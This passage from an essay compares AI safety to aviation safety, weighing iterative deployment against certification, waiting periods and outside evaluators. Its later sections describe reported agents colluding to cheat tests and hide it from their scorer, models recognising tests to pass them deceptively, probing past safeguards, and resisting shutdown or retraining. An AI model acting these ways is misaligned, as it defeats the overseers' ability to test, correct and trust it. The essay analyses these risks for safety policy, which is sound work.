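One exception doesn't refute a claim about aviation as a whole. But the third step needs more care, because AI might resemble either flight software or the parts of an aircraft that became safe through accidents.

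A trained model fails much as software does, because every copy has the same faults from the first day. But engineers learn about a model more as they learn about a metal, by testing samples and inferring how the rest will behave. Inspectors can find a fatigue crack in metal while it is still growing, and reviewers can check code against its requirements line by line, but neither method works on a model's weights.

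AI does have one advantage over aviation, which is that it gets used far more. Suppose a model answers a billion requests a day. A fault that affects one request in a million will appear a thousand times a day, so engineers could find it almost immediately. Learning from service should therefore work better for chatbots than it did for airliners when faults are common and mild. But a fault that affects one request in a trillion would appear only about once every three years. If its first appearance did enormous harm, the years without it would have looked like evidence of safety.

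### Replies in defence of iteration

A defender of the argument can point out that passengers depend on the whole aircraft, not just its software, and that aircraft did become safer as people learned from crashes. Crashes led to improvements in airframes, engines, crew procedures and even software requirements, which Airbus and Boeing changed after the Warsaw and 737 MAX crashes.

Decker's example of engine fatigue closely resembles a real accident. In April 2018, a fan blade broke off in an engine of a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737, and one passenger died. The accident report, which the supplement quotes as a model of serious engineering, traced the break to a fatigue crack at the root of the blade, close to where engineers had predicted the greatest stress. The blade had been through 32,636 cycles, roughly one per flight. A blade that broke in 2016 had been through 38,152, and 15 other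 cracked blades averaged about 33,000. Airlines could therefore work out which engines to inspect first.

This reply preserves the historical case for much of the aircraft, but its defender has more to prove about AI. Investigators could examine the broken blade under a microscope and use its age to find other blades at risk. When a model does harm, they have no comparable fracture to examine, and they can't use a count of past requests to estimate how close another model is to failing.

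Another reply is that iteration includes testing and fixing before release. Flight software is then no exception, but the argument is no longer a reason to prefer deployment to a pause. It also doesn't show when developers may stop testing and release. DO-178C sets that stopping point for flight software, and a regulator decides whether a company has reached it.

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment falls between testing before release and learning from accidents. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap, and so at first withheld its early language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

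OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the policy in practice. During limited internal use, a model built for very long tasks behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, changed the model's training, and added a monitor that assesses the whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. It then restored limited access and, over the next several weeks, saw no serious evasion of the new safeguards.

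This resembles a flight test programme, with few users, close observation and the ability to stop. It is good evidence that cautious use can find faults that laboratory tests miss, but much weaker evidence that the repaired model is safe, because several weeks is a short time and OpenAI was judging its own repair.

The policy also leaves open who has to prove what. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the company's statement of its policy for favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In aviation, the applicant has to show that an aircraft is safe before it can carry passengers.

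A third defence of iteration draws on Downer's argument that the industry relied on stable designs and long experience more than its official methods suggest. If Downer is right, critics of iteration can't claim that engineers made flight software safe through foresight alone.

But that experience was useful because the next aircraft was so much like the last. AI companies change their products much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, because they delegate much of the work to AI. OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Anyone who defends iteration on Downer's grounds should want AI companies to slow down and change less at a time.

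### Does it follow that AI should be assured first?

A critic of iterative AI safety might instead argue that governments should require approval of AI before it is used, as aviation regulators do for critical software before it carries passengers. This argument also depends on the two technologies being similar. Assurance worked for flight software because developers had a specification, a fairly stable design, and independent checkers, and because an authority could refuse approval.

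The specification is the hardest of these to provide for a general-purpose model, but current proposals make a start. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments regulate the most powerful models roughly as the FAA regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

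This is like the list of failure conditions that begins an aviation safety assessment, except that nobody has agreed on how rare each danger must be. NASA, by comparison, accepts at most a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a rocket launch, according to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Amodei, quoted in the same supplement, puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%.

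A stable design seems further away. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that America's leading AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The gap may be shrinking further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). If a company replaces a model within months, the model never builds up as long a record as the 2017 software that some airlines still prefer for the 737 MAX.

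Amodei's essay proposes waiting periods to slow this down. After training a frontier model, meaning one more capable than any before it, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

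Critics think the wait is far too short. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After learning that Anthropic would wait 14 days, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of how AI might speed up its own development until it reached superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait delayed that point by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are shorter than the year or two that Amodei had hoped in September pacing might gain. They were small because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The result depends on the assumptions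 of one forecasting model, but the reason for it would apply to many others.

A 14-day waiting period also ends on schedule, whatever anyone has learned, whereas a company following DO-178C isn't finished until it has met the standard's objectives. Anthropic's training delay is a little closer to DO-178C, since Amodei has promised to extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its security and safety work by January, although Anthropic itself will decide whether that work is satisfactory.

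AI companies have moved furthest towards aviation practice in independent checking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators are to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. METR has since begun this work. Like the FAA's reviews during software development, these checks begin long before the product is complete.

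An AI company's use of invited evaluators is less like FAA oversight in what happens after a bad report. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that the company offering to lead is currently winning the race. The company engineers who check flight software for the FAA have a similar conflict of interest, but the FAA delegates their authority and can revoke it. Invited evaluators can publish what they find, but they can't take the model out of service.

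Proposals for laws differ on this point. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied Amodei's June essay, calls for developers to publish regular risk reports and have at least one qualified outsider publish a review of them. Amodei's essay goes further and would let the government block a model that poses unacceptable risks in the four areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again calls for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, this time in an outline for legislation.

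Another proposed US framework would require a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models before release. But the centre couldn't block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the rule's effectiveness would then depend on the centre's staffing. In aviation, the manufacturer has to wait until the review is finished. By early December, Congress had not created any equivalent of the type certificate for AI models, though officials could apply pressure by other means.

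Requiring full assurance today would therefore mean asking for evidence that nobody knows how to produce for a general-purpose model. That doesn't make it safe to release the model without the evidence. Aviation regulators face the same problem with neural networks, and they start with uses where a failure would do little harm. This approach is harder to apply to a chatbot or a coding agent because the same model serves both harmless and dangerous uses.

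Amodei also doubts that the comparison with the FAA will hold for long. In Amodei's view, the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, because they would threaten humanity and not just public safety. Governments might then need stricter measures than testing before release.

### Faults that work against the tests

Aviation's methods, both before and after approval, assume that a fault doesn't react to people looking for it. A crack in a fan blade is the same size whether or not an inspector is present. Scott Alexander, replying to Decker on Astral Codex Ten, argues that this assumption may not hold for AI.

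Alexander asks Decker to imagine being enslaved by demons who think very slowly but are much too strong to fight. They beat Decker for every mistake and escape attempt until Decker stops making either. Then they decide to make a million copies of Decker with superhuman strength. Decker asks how they will control the copies, and the demons say they will do what has worked so far and punish any new problems as they appear. But a person in Decker's position would obey while the demons were stronger and revolt once they weren't, so months of good behaviour give the demons very little evidence of how the copies will behave.

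The comparison with AI concerns what training teaches. Companies use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Nobody knows in detail what this changes inside the model. Alexander compares it to punishing a child for stealing cookies. The child may come to accept that stealing is wrong, or may just learn not to get caught. If a company rewards a model for passing tests, some of which can't be passed honestly, and penalises only the cheating it detects, the model can score highest by cheating without being detected.

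Alexander's main evidence is an incident in 2026 in which AI agents under test at OpenAI cooperated to cheat and to hide the cheating from the system that scored them. Aircraft have no equivalent. Alexander places AI somewhere between aeroplanes and people. In a footnote, Alexander admits that this kind of misbehaviour doesn't seem to spread immediately to situations unlike the training that caused it, and that companies are working to fix the specific problem. Both points weaken the incident as evidence about future systems, though it still counts against the view that such behaviour couldn't happen.

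Decker's possible answer is to use AI systems to watch each other. Decker asks why this should fail when dictatorships can last without seeing their citizens' motives and desires. An overseer who could read an AI's motives would be far better placed than Alexander's demons, but researchers can't yet read them reliably. One commenter on Decker's essay points out that when a highly capable model starts to behave well, its trainers can't tell whether its goals have changed or it has only learned what they expect to see.

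A short calculation shows how much this matters to learning from experience. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, and the fault is an ordinary one that shows up in one test in 100, the chance of passing 500 tests anyway is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. After 500 clean tests, the assessor should be more than 99% confident that the system has no such fault. Now suppose that a faulty system would recognise the tests and pass all of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

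0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The assessor has learned nothing, and would have learned nothing from a billion tests. A long service record has the same weakness if the system behaves well as long as people can correct it.

Assurance before release doesn't automatically do better, because much of it also consists of tests. For example, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The cars passed, and the deception was discovered after researchers measured their exhaust on the road. People had written the deceptive software, so independent reviewers with access to the source code could have found a function that no legitimate requirement explained, but a neural network may contain no such separate function for reviewers to find.

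Some parts of flight software assurance don't rely on the software behaving well. Monitors, for example, limit the damage when software fails, which is a sensible precaution with a model that might be working against its makers. A mathematical proof that covers every input also holds whatever the model is trying to do.

Even these methods need changes, however, because aviation engineers' calculations assume that failures happen by chance. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, independently of each other, they fail together once in a million. But an AI system looking for a way past both safeguards may try thousands of approaches until it finds one that defeats both. Designers would have to show that no such approach exists, or at least that the system couldn't find it, which is more a problem for computer security than for reliability engineering.

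For faults of this kind, assurance should therefore work better than learning from accidents only to the extent that its evidence doesn't depend on how the model behaves when tested. Strict limits on what a model can access provide some evidence like this. Proofs do too, but for large models they cover very little so far.

### Would there be a second attempt?

LeCun's version of the aviation argument assumes that people will survive AI's mistakes and correct them. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* denies this for superintelligence and says that "humanity only gets one real shot".

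This view doesn't require the problem to be especially hard. Aircraft designers needed many attempts at problems that look simple in hindsight. They could keep trying because each crash destroyed only one aircraft, investigators could study the wreckage, and regulators could ground the rest of the fleet. A sufficiently capable AI might prevent people from shutting it down or retraining it. In that case even an easily fixed fault could be permanent, because nobody would be able to fix it.

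Engineers also may not be able to find the fault in a weaker system first. An AI that is too weak to take control cannot reveal the fault by doing so, and if it can recognise its own weakness, it has a reason to behave. Some faults also appear only at higher performance, as with the navigation software that Ariane 5 reused from Ariane 4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, but thinks Amodei merely asserts that careful operation and moderate caution will also be enough for much more powerful ones.

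The best answer is that companies release a series of AI models, each somewhat more capable than the last, so a tendency to deceive or to ignore limits is likely to show up in clumsy forms before any model is good at it. Models have already cheated on tests and evaded restrictions, giving researchers real examples to study with far less harm than a plane crash, and companies have responded with new tests and monitors. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the dangers of AI in the models of the time was like studying human psychology in bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If the same faults keep appearing early, developers will have had a chance to work on them before the first dangerous system arrives.

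This answer works only if the early fault is visible and its repair also works on later models. Alexander's argument makes both doubtful for deception, since punishing clumsy attempts may leave only the skilful ones. But if every earlier model shows its faults openly, people who expect a single decisive attempt also need to explain why the last model before disaster won't.

Iterative safety also depends on how quickly companies learn from problems. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, even if they behaved no worse than some agents already had. Aviation has sometimes corrected software that quickly, as in the A320 recall, but airlines may take more than a decade to finish the changes that followed the 737 MAX crashes. AI companies would have to learn as quickly as aviation did in the A320 recall every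 time.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested gaining time by limiting how far superintelligence can surpass people and raising the limit as confidence in safety measures grows (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Confidence in a new airliner can similarly grow as it completes more flights, but those flights are all by the same type of aircraft. Raising the limit on AI would introduce a different, more capable system, for which the earlier record is a less reliable guide.

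Developers would be more likely to get useful warnings about strong models from weak ones if they took smaller steps and studied the models more between steps. So the best answer to the single-attempt objection is also a reason to slow down. Decker opposes slowing down because it would let other companies catch up, and they might care less about safety than the current leaders. *AI 2040* tries to avoid this by slowing every AI project in the world at once, which Decker considers impractical. Aircraft makers rarely face this dilemma, because a rival that skipped certification could not legally sell its airliners.
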